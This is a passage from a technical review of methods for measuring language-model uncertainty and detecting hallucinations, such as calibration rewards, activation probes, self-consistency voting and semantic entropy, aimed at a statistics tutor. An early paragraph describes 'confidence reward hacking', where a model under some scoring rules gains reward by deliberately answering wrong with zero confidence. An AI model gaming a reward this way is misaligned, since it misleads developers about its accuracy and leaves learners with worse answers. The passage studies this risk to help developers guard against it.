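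The confidence part uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. Squared error is a simple example. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 100%, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. Stating 60% gives the lowest expected penalty. The reward also includes the first term, c, because a model rewarded only for calibration could give an absurd answer to every question, state a confidence of 0%, and be perfectly calibrated.

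Even with that term, some scoring rules can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. If a logarithmic penalty replaces squared error, the reward is c plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, whether its answer was right or wrong. A model with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 if it does its best and reports 50%, but it would get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under squared error, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.25, which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes that the guarantee of answers that are both accurate and calibrated applies only to a particular class of proper scoring rules.

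*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrated what it calls confidence reward hacking on practical datasets. The earlier RLCR work had tried rewards that allowed it but had not shown clear evidence of it in practice. Developers therefore have to check accuracy as well as calibration after this kind of training, since a model could have improved its calibration by giving up on difficult questions.

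Another version treats confidence as a bet, so a confident answer brings the model a large reward if it is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. Stangel and colleagues developed this method, and *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to train a model for medical diagnosis. The method requires a label for whether each answer was right, but not for how confident the model should have been.

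That requirement is easy to meet for a diagnosis or a sum but difficult for an explanation, because someone has to grade the explanation, not just the final answer.

### Hedging in the model's reasons

A model's output may also show uncertainty without a prompt asking for it. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined the short reasons that GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave while labelling transcripts of maths lessons. The labels identified teaching moves, such as restating what a student said or pressing a student to justify an answer. Experts had already labelled the same transcripts, so the researchers could tell which of the models' 30,300 labels were right.

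Hedging words such as "might" and "could" were about five times as common in the reasons for wrong labels as in the reasons for right ones, and words such as "think" and "realize" were about twice as common. "Because" and "therefore" were more common in the reasons for right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong labels. Reasons for wrong labels were also longer for most of the teaching moves.

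In a held-out test, a classifier that saw only the words of each reason correctly judged whether the label was right or wrong 81% of the time. The paper's other figures imply that always guessing the more common verdict would have been correct about 54% of the time. It is less clear how many wrong labels the classifier caught, because the abstract describes its 85% recall as the share of wrong labels found, while the results section describes it as the share of right labels kept. If the results section is correct, the same figures imply that the classifier found about 76% of the wrong labels.

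Hedging in a model's explanation does not always express doubt about its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a wrong label and explained that the teacher was "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues cite "might not be" as a sign that the model was uncertain, but the phrase describes the idea being discussed in the classroom, not the model's confidence in its label. The classifier may have learned which lesson content the models tend to mislabel. Words such as "verbatim", which are specific to the labelling task, also helped it.

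A detector built this way would need retraining before it could check explanations for students. In statistics, hedging words are often part of the right answer. "If the method did nothing, a gap this large could still turn up by chance" describes a p-value carefully, while "there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true" is wrong but contains no hedge. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were the hardest to detect, and Ahtisham and colleagues suspect that the method will work less well as models write more fluently.

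### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. This conversion keeps the information needed to choose a token but may discard other information, including signs that an answer is unreliable. Researchers use probes to look for those signs in the activations.

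Training one takes several steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and have the model answer them.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong, by hand or with another model.
3. Record the activations at a chosen layer, for one or more tokens of each answer.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the marks from those numbers.
5. Test it on answers that it did not see in training.

The simplest kind of probe gives each number in the activation h a weight, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right:

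P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b without changing the language model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once the probe is trained, running it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations to write its answer.

### Zhou, Medina and Chawla's reliability estimator

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tried to improve on this by choosing which tokens the probe should use. They apply "confabulation" to fluent incorrect answers in general, whether or not the answer would change on a second attempt. Their method scores each token by how much evidence the model has for its leading candidates, based on the raw scores (logits) that the model later converts into probabilities. If a₁ to a_K are the logits of the K leading tokens, the uncertainty is

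EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

High logits count as strong evidence and give low uncertainty. The probe then averages the activations of several tokens selected by this measure.

They tested it on Fanar, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, from a set of maths problems, and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular but false answers. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the three models.

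| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Maths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe on tokens chosen by uncertainty | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The probes beat both simpler methods overall, but a probe on the last token did as well on average as probes on tokens chosen by uncertainty, so the improvement seems to come from using activations rather than from how the tokens are chosen. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most uncertain tokens are especially useful, but the combination they single out as best in their comparison of tokens averages the five least uncertain tokens with the last one.

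The probes had almost no advantage over token probabilities on general-knowledge questions, and token probabilities are much easier to obtain. The probes' advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, where token probabilities did little better than guessing. Of the three datasets, TruthfulQA has the questions most like a student's question about p-values, because they too have a false answer that is widespread and appealing.

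In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues added passages to questions that the models could usually answer. Some of these passages had been rewritten by GPT-4.1 mini to contain plausible falsehoods. The models often adopted the false information, and their uncertainty stayed low or fell. In one example, the researchers asked Qwen who the US president was. With no passage, its uncertainty was 0.045, calculated from the logits for its five leading tokens. When the prompt included the false claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model began to write that name, and its uncertainty fell to 0.033.

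A student who pastes mistaken lecture notes into a chatbot could cause the same kind of error. The model would have high confidence in the wrong answer because the notes support it. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well their probes detect wrong answers caused by a misleading passage.

### New subjects and access to the model

A probe learns from the answers its developer has marked, so it may work less well on other subjects. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, but Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022, using a similar method that predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They drew 30 answers to each training question and trained the method to predict the share that were right. Unlike an ordinary probe, their method retrained the whole model along with the classifier, so the results are only a rough guide to how a probe would perform on other subjects.

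| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so maths word problems were new in both cases. Training on trivia gave useful predictions for arithmetic but poor ones for stories and word problems. Adding more varied training tasks improved the predictions, even for word problems. Calibration transferred less well than AUROC, and the trivia-trained classifier was mostly underconfident on new tasks. A flag with a fixed threshold would therefore raise many false alarms on those tasks.

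Moslonka and colleagues' trained score, which uses token entropies instead of activations, also did worse on unfamiliar material. It averaged 0.84 on the trivia questions it was trained on and 0.69 on a second set of factual questions. The untrained version also fell, from 0.77 to 0.65, so the second set was harder regardless of training. But training also helped less on the second set, adding about 0.04 compared with about 0.07 on the first.

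A developer who wanted a probe for introductory statistics would do best to train it on marked explanations from that subject. Someone with the right knowledge would have to mark hundreds or thousands of them, and would have to decide whether a correct definition with an arithmetic slip counts as right. Marking only the final answers would take less work, but the probe would then learn to predict whether the final answer is right, not whether the explanation is. The developer would also have to choose a layer by trial and error, because Zhou and colleagues usually got the best results from middle layers but found no principled way to pick one.

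Most study apps could not run the finished probe, because the activations stay on the provider's servers and the app receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li consider such monitoring better suited to in-house AI teams with access to the system. A university that hosts an open model on its own computers has that access, but it would need to train a new probe whenever it replaced the model, because another model's activations follow a different pattern. A provider such as OpenAI or Google could run probes on its own models and send the app a score with each answer.

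## Estimating uncertainty by comparing repeated answers

A developer can ask a model the same question several times and compare what the answers mean. Unlike a single answer, this can show whether the model is uncertain between words with the same meaning, such as "ordinal" and "ordered", or words with different meanings, such as "ordinal" and "nominal". The method works with any model that returns text because it doesn't need token probabilities or activations, but each extra answer takes more time and money.

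### Voting on textbook problems

The simplest way to use repeated answers is self-consistency in its original form, which samples several solutions and keeps the final answer that most of them reach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tried it on teaching material. They had a December 2022 version of ChatGPT solve problems from three algebra textbooks and one statistics textbook, and used its worked solutions as hints. Six undergraduates from a tutoring project checked the hints and found that 32% were wrong. Every faulty hint had both a wrong answer and wrong working.

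The researchers then collected ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and kept the largest group, choosing at random if there was a tie. In an algebra example reproduced in KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, ChatGPT's ten solutions gave three different answers, but seven of the solutions were right, so the largest group had the right answer.

| Subject | Problems | Wrong with one solution | Wrong after a vote of ten |
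|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

The rates after voting are averages over the six checkers, which is why 2% of 15 problems is only about a third of a problem. For the statistics problems, 13% is about three problems. All these rates are out of date, since ChatGPT's 2022 model made many mistakes that current models would not.

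In a second part of the study, 274 adults recruited online took a three-question test, practised on five problems and took the same test again. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points for people with access to ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 points for those with hints written by human tutors, and 1.9 points for those with no hints. ChatGPT's hints raised scores significantly more than no hints (p = 0.011), but not significantly more than human hints (p = 0.416). The ChatGPT group started lowest, at 43.5%, and so had the most room to improve. It finished at 60.5%, while the group with human hints finished at 65.1%.

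Pardos and Bhandari removed the wrong hints by hand, so participants read only correct explanations. The learners' gains therefore don't show that voting made ChatGPT safe to learn from. Another 120 people didn't finish the study.

### Why voting helped less in statistics

Pardos and Bhandari don't explain why errors persisted in statistics, but a possible reason is that voting favours the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over ten answers, with ties broken at random, raises this to about 73%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers that to about 27%.

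When a question has many possible answers, the most common of a model's repeated answers can be right even if most of those answers are wrong. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right and the errors are spread evenly over a dozen other numbers, the most common of ten answers will be right about 85% of the time. Arithmetic slips in algebra tend to scatter like this, but a misunderstood concept tends to produce the same wrong answer each time.

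The statistics problems came from a lesson on independent and mutually exclusive events, which learners often confuse. A problem that asks whether two events are independent has only one possible wrong answer, so all wrong answers to it match. This would explain the result, but three problems from one lesson are too few to establish it, and a single confusion could account for all three.

A much larger data set is consistent with this explanation. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1, with each student sampling 50 answers per question. Ding measured the correlation between the size of the majority and whether the majority was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers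 are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It was higher on AIME for every model and prompt, although the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

### Agreement as a confidence score

The share of samples that agree, which would be 0.7 in KQED's algebra example, can also serve as a confidence score. Ding's correlations were all positive, so agreement is some evidence of correctness, but it isn't enough on its own to justify trusting an answer. The largest GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its results on GPQA Diamond, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. When Ding shuffled the options, the results showed that the model partly favoured an option for its position in the list, so some of the agreement didn't come from knowledge.

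Other confidence scores did no better than agreement between repeated answers. On 50 GPQA questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample was too small to show whether any of the three was better than the others.

Agreement also overstates confidence when the software uses the same samples to choose an answer and to score it. Suppose a model is evenly split between two meanings. Ten samples usually don't divide five and five, and the larger group averages about 6.2, so the software would report an average of 62% confidence in an answer that the model gives only half the time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) correct this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by choosing the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its share in a fresh batch, which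 would average 50% in this example.

One study estimated uncertainty by comparing repeated answers from five commercial models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral) on three sets of open-ended questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These estimates were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence for most combinations of model and question set.

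### SelfCheckGPT

Votes are harder to count when the answers are explanations rather than numbers or letters, because no two samples will have the same wording. SelfCheckGPT (2023) takes one reply and checks each of its sentences against several other replies to the same question. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model judges whether each of the other replies supports the sentence. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything unclear scores 0.5, and the average is the sentence's doubt score. For example, if the judgments for "A p-value is the chance that the null hypothesis is true" are one "yes" and four "no", that sentence scores 0.8.

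Muhammed and colleagues tested this and related methods on biographies and on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 AIME problems, and concluded that the methods detect wrong solutions well but struggle to confirm right ones. They scored the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, unlike AUROC, random guessing scores the share of items in the category being detected. Most methods scored between 85 and 96 out of 100 at finding wrong maths solutions, but guessing would score about 86, because about 86% of the solutions contained an error.

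The same caution applies to confirming right answers. SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5 as the judge scored 67 on the biographies, where guessing would score 27, and 57 on the maths, where guessing would score 14. Much of that drop comes from the smaller share of right answers in the maths. With GPT-4o as the judge, however, a similar method did become less accurate, falling from 74 on the biographies to 24 on the maths.

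### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The second step groups the answers using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "A rating is ordinal" and "Ratings are ordinal variables" pass this test, but "A rating is ordinal" and "A rating is nominal" fail. A language model judges entailment and is given the question along with the answers, because a one-word answer such as "Ordinal" entails nothing on its own. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts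 a new group if none matches.

If p(c) is the probability of group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

The original version gets p(c) by adding the length-normalized probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so they sum to 1. A discrete version counts the answers in each group instead, so it also works when the provider hides token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

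Suppose ten students ask what p = 0.03 means and their answers fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the method did nothing, a gap this large would turn up 3% of the time. | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| The null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The method raised scores by 3%. | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it can range from −1 × ln 1 = 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all have different meanings.

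This score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it is the same for all ten students. If the system flagged every answer to questions scoring above 0.5, it would correctly warn the four misinformed students but give a false alarm to the six with the right definition. The score would still be 0.90 if six answers had contained the 3% misconception and three the right definition.

### Where grouping goes wrong

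Grouping answers by meaning can fail, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples. They asked a LLaMA 2 model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. Because the year doesn't entail the full date, the software put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, classified the answer correctly because the sentences were nearly identical.

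This mistake can easily occur in tutoring. One explanation of p-values might include an example that another lacks, or mention that the data must be "at least as extreme" when another doesn't. Whether such an omission matters depends on what the student asked, and an entailment test can't determine that. Farquhar and colleagues handle paragraphs by splitting them into separate claims, which adds steps and introduces other errors.

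The order of the answers can also change the score. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, the software compares both of the others with B and forms one group. If A comes first, B joins it but C starts a second group. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* proposes giving each answer partial membership in several groups, so the result doesn't depend on the order or on a yes-or-no decision for each pair.

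### How well semantic entropy detected errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023: three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, all long superseded. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple maths word problems. The models had to answer in one sentence, without the source passages that would have made the questions too easy. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROCs were:

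| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer | 0.691 |
| Probe on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

The comparison with naive entropy is the most direct evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps, since both methods used repeated answers. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across models, whereas the probe got worse when its training questions came from a different set.

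Semantic entropy isn't designed to detect consistent errors, yet it outperformed a probe that could in principle detect any kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues took this as a sign that confabulations made up a large share of the mistakes. If so, resampling could flag many of them. But the result could also mean that the probe was weak, since it was a simple classifier and later probes have done better. Farquhar and colleagues also noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and suggested that it might become more competitive in very capable models.

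### Better estimates from few samples

Ten samples can miss meanings that the model would give occasionally. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete version therefore underestimates semantic entropy on average. They corrected it with a method from ecology, related to the birdwatcher's estimate of how likely the next bird is to be a new species. If f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once among n samples, then

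estimated coverage = 1 − f₁/n

In the p-value example, one meaning appears only once among the ten answers, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. This means the observed meanings probably account for about 90% of the answers the model would give, and the rest would have meanings not yet seen. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 3.3. A standard correction from ecology scales the group shares by the coverage and allows for rare groups that a small sample would miss. It raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06.

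McCabe and colleagues combined this coverage method with a second measure of the number of distinct meanings, based on entailment scores, to build their own estimator. They took the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and tested how closely ten samples could match it. Their estimator was more accurate than the plain count for all 20 combinations of five small open models and four question sets. For spotting wrong answers, estimating the number of meanings alone worked as well as or better than most of the more complicated methods they tried. But if all ten samples agree, no meaning appears just once, so the coverage estimate is 100% and the ecological correction leaves the entropy at 0.

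Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, wanted a score that could still vary in that case. They group the answers as before but average the tokens' logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so with two candidate tokens, logits of 15 and 13 give the same probabilities (88% and 12%) as logits of 5 and 3. Ma and colleagues treat high logits as a sign that the model has had more relevant training, so they would trust the answer with logits of 15 and 13 more.

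On trivia and Chinese factual questions, semantic energy raised the AUROC from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81 for two open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B. When all the samples agreed in meaning, semantic entropy could do no better than 0.50, while semantic energy scored 0.59–0.67, which is better but still far too low for a reliable flag. Semantic energy also requires the logits, so an app that receives only text can't use it.

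### Tests that flatter the detectors

To measure an AUROC, researchers have to mark each answer right or wrong, and some common ways of marking them have made detectors look better than they are. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ROUGE-L, a measure originally designed for summaries. ROUGE-L scores a model's answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer and finding the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Researchers typically count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations.

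ROUGE measures word overlap, so it can mark a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Suppose the reference answer is "ordinal" and the model writes "A rating is an ordinal variable." This correct answer contains the whole reference, but it scores only 0.29 because just one of its six words matches. If the reference is "A rating is ordinal" and the model writes "A rating is nominal", the answer is wrong but scores 0.75 because three of its four words match.

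The paper compared ROUGE's marks with those of GPT-4o mini, a language model that judged whether each answer had the right meaning. On 200 answers that people also checked, GPT-4o mini's marks matched theirs far more closely than ROUGE's did. The researchers then recalculated the AUROCs of several detectors for two small open models. The table gives averages over three question sets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE → language model | Mistral 7B: ROUGE → language model |
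|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| EigenScore, based on how activations vary between samples | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.66 |

Semantic entropy was the most stable method and had the highest average for both models once the marking was more accurate. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one question set. That percentage is the fall divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop was about 31%.

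Long answers were a large part of the problem. ROUGE consistently scored answers of more than 100 tokens below 0.3, whether or not they were true, so a detector that mostly measured length would seem good at finding errors. Answers marked wrong by the better method also tended to be longer, which made length a real but crude clue. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of the samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

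This criticism does not overturn Farquhar and colleagues' result of 0.790, because they checked their automatic marking against human judgements. Their score is also not far above the 0.71 to 0.76 that semantic entropy achieved here when the language model marked the answers.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found another flaw in detector tests. In four of six widely used data sets, the prompt contained the answer, so a detector could do well by picking up differences in wording. On HaluEval, one of the four, a program that compared only the texts of right and wrong answers, with no information about the model's uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.98.

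The other two data sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, had freely written answers and no such clue. On HaluBench, trained probes averaged about 0.88 across twelve open models, while methods not trained on labelled answers did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied passages, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *BEACON* (2026) also reports low scores on its own test, 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for a detector combining 31 features.

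Semantic entropy did much worse in these results than in Farquhar and colleagues', probably partly because the type of test was different. RAGTruth includes answers already marked by experts, so the models under test seem to have been judged on text they did not write. Asking a model the same question again shows how uncertain it is about its own answer, which may reveal little about another model's answer. To find out how well semantic entropy would work in a statistics tutor, a developer would need to test it on the tutor's own explanations, with reliable marking.

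### The cost of asking again

According to Villani and colleagues, methods that compare repeated answers usually draw five or ten samples. With ten samples, a study app that normally makes one model call per question has to make ten, or eleven if it shows the student a separate answer written at a low temperature. Semantic entropy also needs entailment checks. If all ten answers match, the software compares each of the last nine with the first in both directions, which takes 18 calls, but if all ten differ, it may need as many as 90. A small model can handle these checks, and the samples can run in parallel so the student doesn't have to wait ten times as long, but the app's owner still pays for all of them.

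Comparing repeated answers takes more computation when the answers are longer. Ten explanations of 200 tokens come to 2,000 tokens, but a reasoning model might write thousands of tokens before each explanation. A probe takes much less computation. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, running one added between about a tenth of a second and just over a second per prompt, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten more passes through the model.

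For reasoning models, a developer may be able to save money by combining agreement with stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that both measures improved with more samples, but agreement was consistently worse. Using both with two samples worked better than using either alone with many. Two samples alone give a poor estimate of agreement. In the p-value example, two random answers would have the same meaning about 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), even though the model is clearly unsure.

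Evidence from recent commercial models is limited. Wang and colleagues' calibration results are encouraging, but in an exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, Ding found the same overconfidence as in GPT-4.1. Both studies predate the leading models of November 2026. Agreement between repeated answers may also be less informative when models reason more, because *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that more reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent.

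## Wrong answers that the model repeats with confidence

Suppose ten students ask a model what p = 0.03 means, and it wrongly tells all ten that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. The semantic entropy of these answers is 0, the lowest possible score, so any threshold low enough to flag them would flag every other answer too. A model that has thoroughly learned a misconception can answer as consistently as one that has learned the right definition.

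### How detectors do on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well existing methods detect them. They counted the errors that nine open models from 2024 (five Qwen2.5 and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters) made on trivia and on science questions from the SciQ dataset. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models pick up new misconceptions, because a model whose answers vary less will also repeat errors that a smaller model would make only some of the time.

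The researchers then built two tests for each of four models. Both contained right answers, but the wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one test and all self-consistent errors in the other, in equal numbers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
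| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

An AUROC of 0.46 means that the wrong answers tended to score as slightly less uncertain than the right ones. The test included only wrong answers that stayed the same between samples, while right answers sometimes vary. Across all four models and both subjects, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these self-consistent errors.

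That collapse was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed and then tested a method that looks for disagreement. Token probability and P(True) also did much worse on these errors, which is more informative because neither method compares samples. Probes held up best, though they too lost accuracy. Tan and colleagues concluded that a model's activations may not contain enough evidence to detect its self-consistent errors.

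### Evidence from newer models

Recent leading models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to repeat the ones they make. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from the American law school admission test, with models answering each question five times. On an official test of 77 questions, the leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions, and they repeated their few errors every time. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, a majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

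Ding found more errors of this kind in a test of 48 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that was slightly more accurate overall, 20% of such answers were wrong. The difference between the two error rates is uncertain because the test had so few questions.

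The share of errors that repeat also varies widely between models of similar size. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small open models questions about financial reports and sampled eight more answers to each. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, with 70% of its answers right. But 19% of its answers were wrong and unanimous across the samples, which is nearly two-thirds of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B was right 60% of the time, and 5% of its answers were wrong and unanimous, or about one error in eight. A developer who replaced Llama with Qwen would get fewer wrong answers, but resampling would miss far more of them.

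Most of these questions are harder or more specialized than those in a first statistics course, so the figures don't measure how often a current model would repeat a misconception about p-values. The closest evidence is from Deutsch and Oca's study, in which GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials on two university mechanics questions.

### Why errors repeat

Post-training seems to be one reason models repeat wrong answers with confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the base models' answers and 2.5% to 9.3% of the post-trained models'. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced one of these errors, the post-trained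 models gave the same false answer all ten times in 68.4% of cases.

Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for post-trained ones. But Huang and colleagues describe repeated sampling only for the confident errors, so 0.51 may be too pessimistic for a model's answers in general. They attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights, but their figures only partly support this. When they removed the chat formatting from the prompts, about 51% of the increase remained for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B, so chat formatting seems to account for about half of the increase or more.

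*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested the effect of reasoning before answering, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their weights. On 500 maths problems, switching it on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched, from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. It also made the models more accurate. Across five question sets, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the sampled answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. A student would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones would be harder to detect by asking again.

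A model may repeat an error even if it can produce the right answer under other conditions. *HACK* (2025) studied hallucinations about facts the models knew and found that 9% to 43% of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides confident errors into those that some change of wording, instruction or sampling setting can correct and those that no such change can. It calls the second kind "confabulations", which is nearly the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues define the term.

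A model that defines p-values incorrectly in a long explanation might still correctly answer "no" when asked, "Is a p-value the chance that the null hypothesis is true?" But a student would probably not think to ask that without already suspecting the mistake.

### Common misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to compare probes with methods that rely on a model's output. The table gives AUROCs for four models, two of them from 2019.

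| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The probes had an advantage only on misconceptions. On three sets of more ordinary questions, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, about the same as a simple classifier based on activations.

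The test design also favoured probes. The probes were given right and wrong answers from the question set rather than answers the models had written. Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Zhou and colleagues' probes averaged only 0.74 on TruthfulQA with other models.

A developer cannot rely on a probe trained only on TruthfulQA to work on other kinds of questions. When Cho and colleagues tested such probes on three other question sets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several question sets raised the AUROC on sets not used in training to between 0.73 and 0.91 for post-trained models. The training examples for a statistics tutor's probe should include the misconceptions it is supposed to catch.

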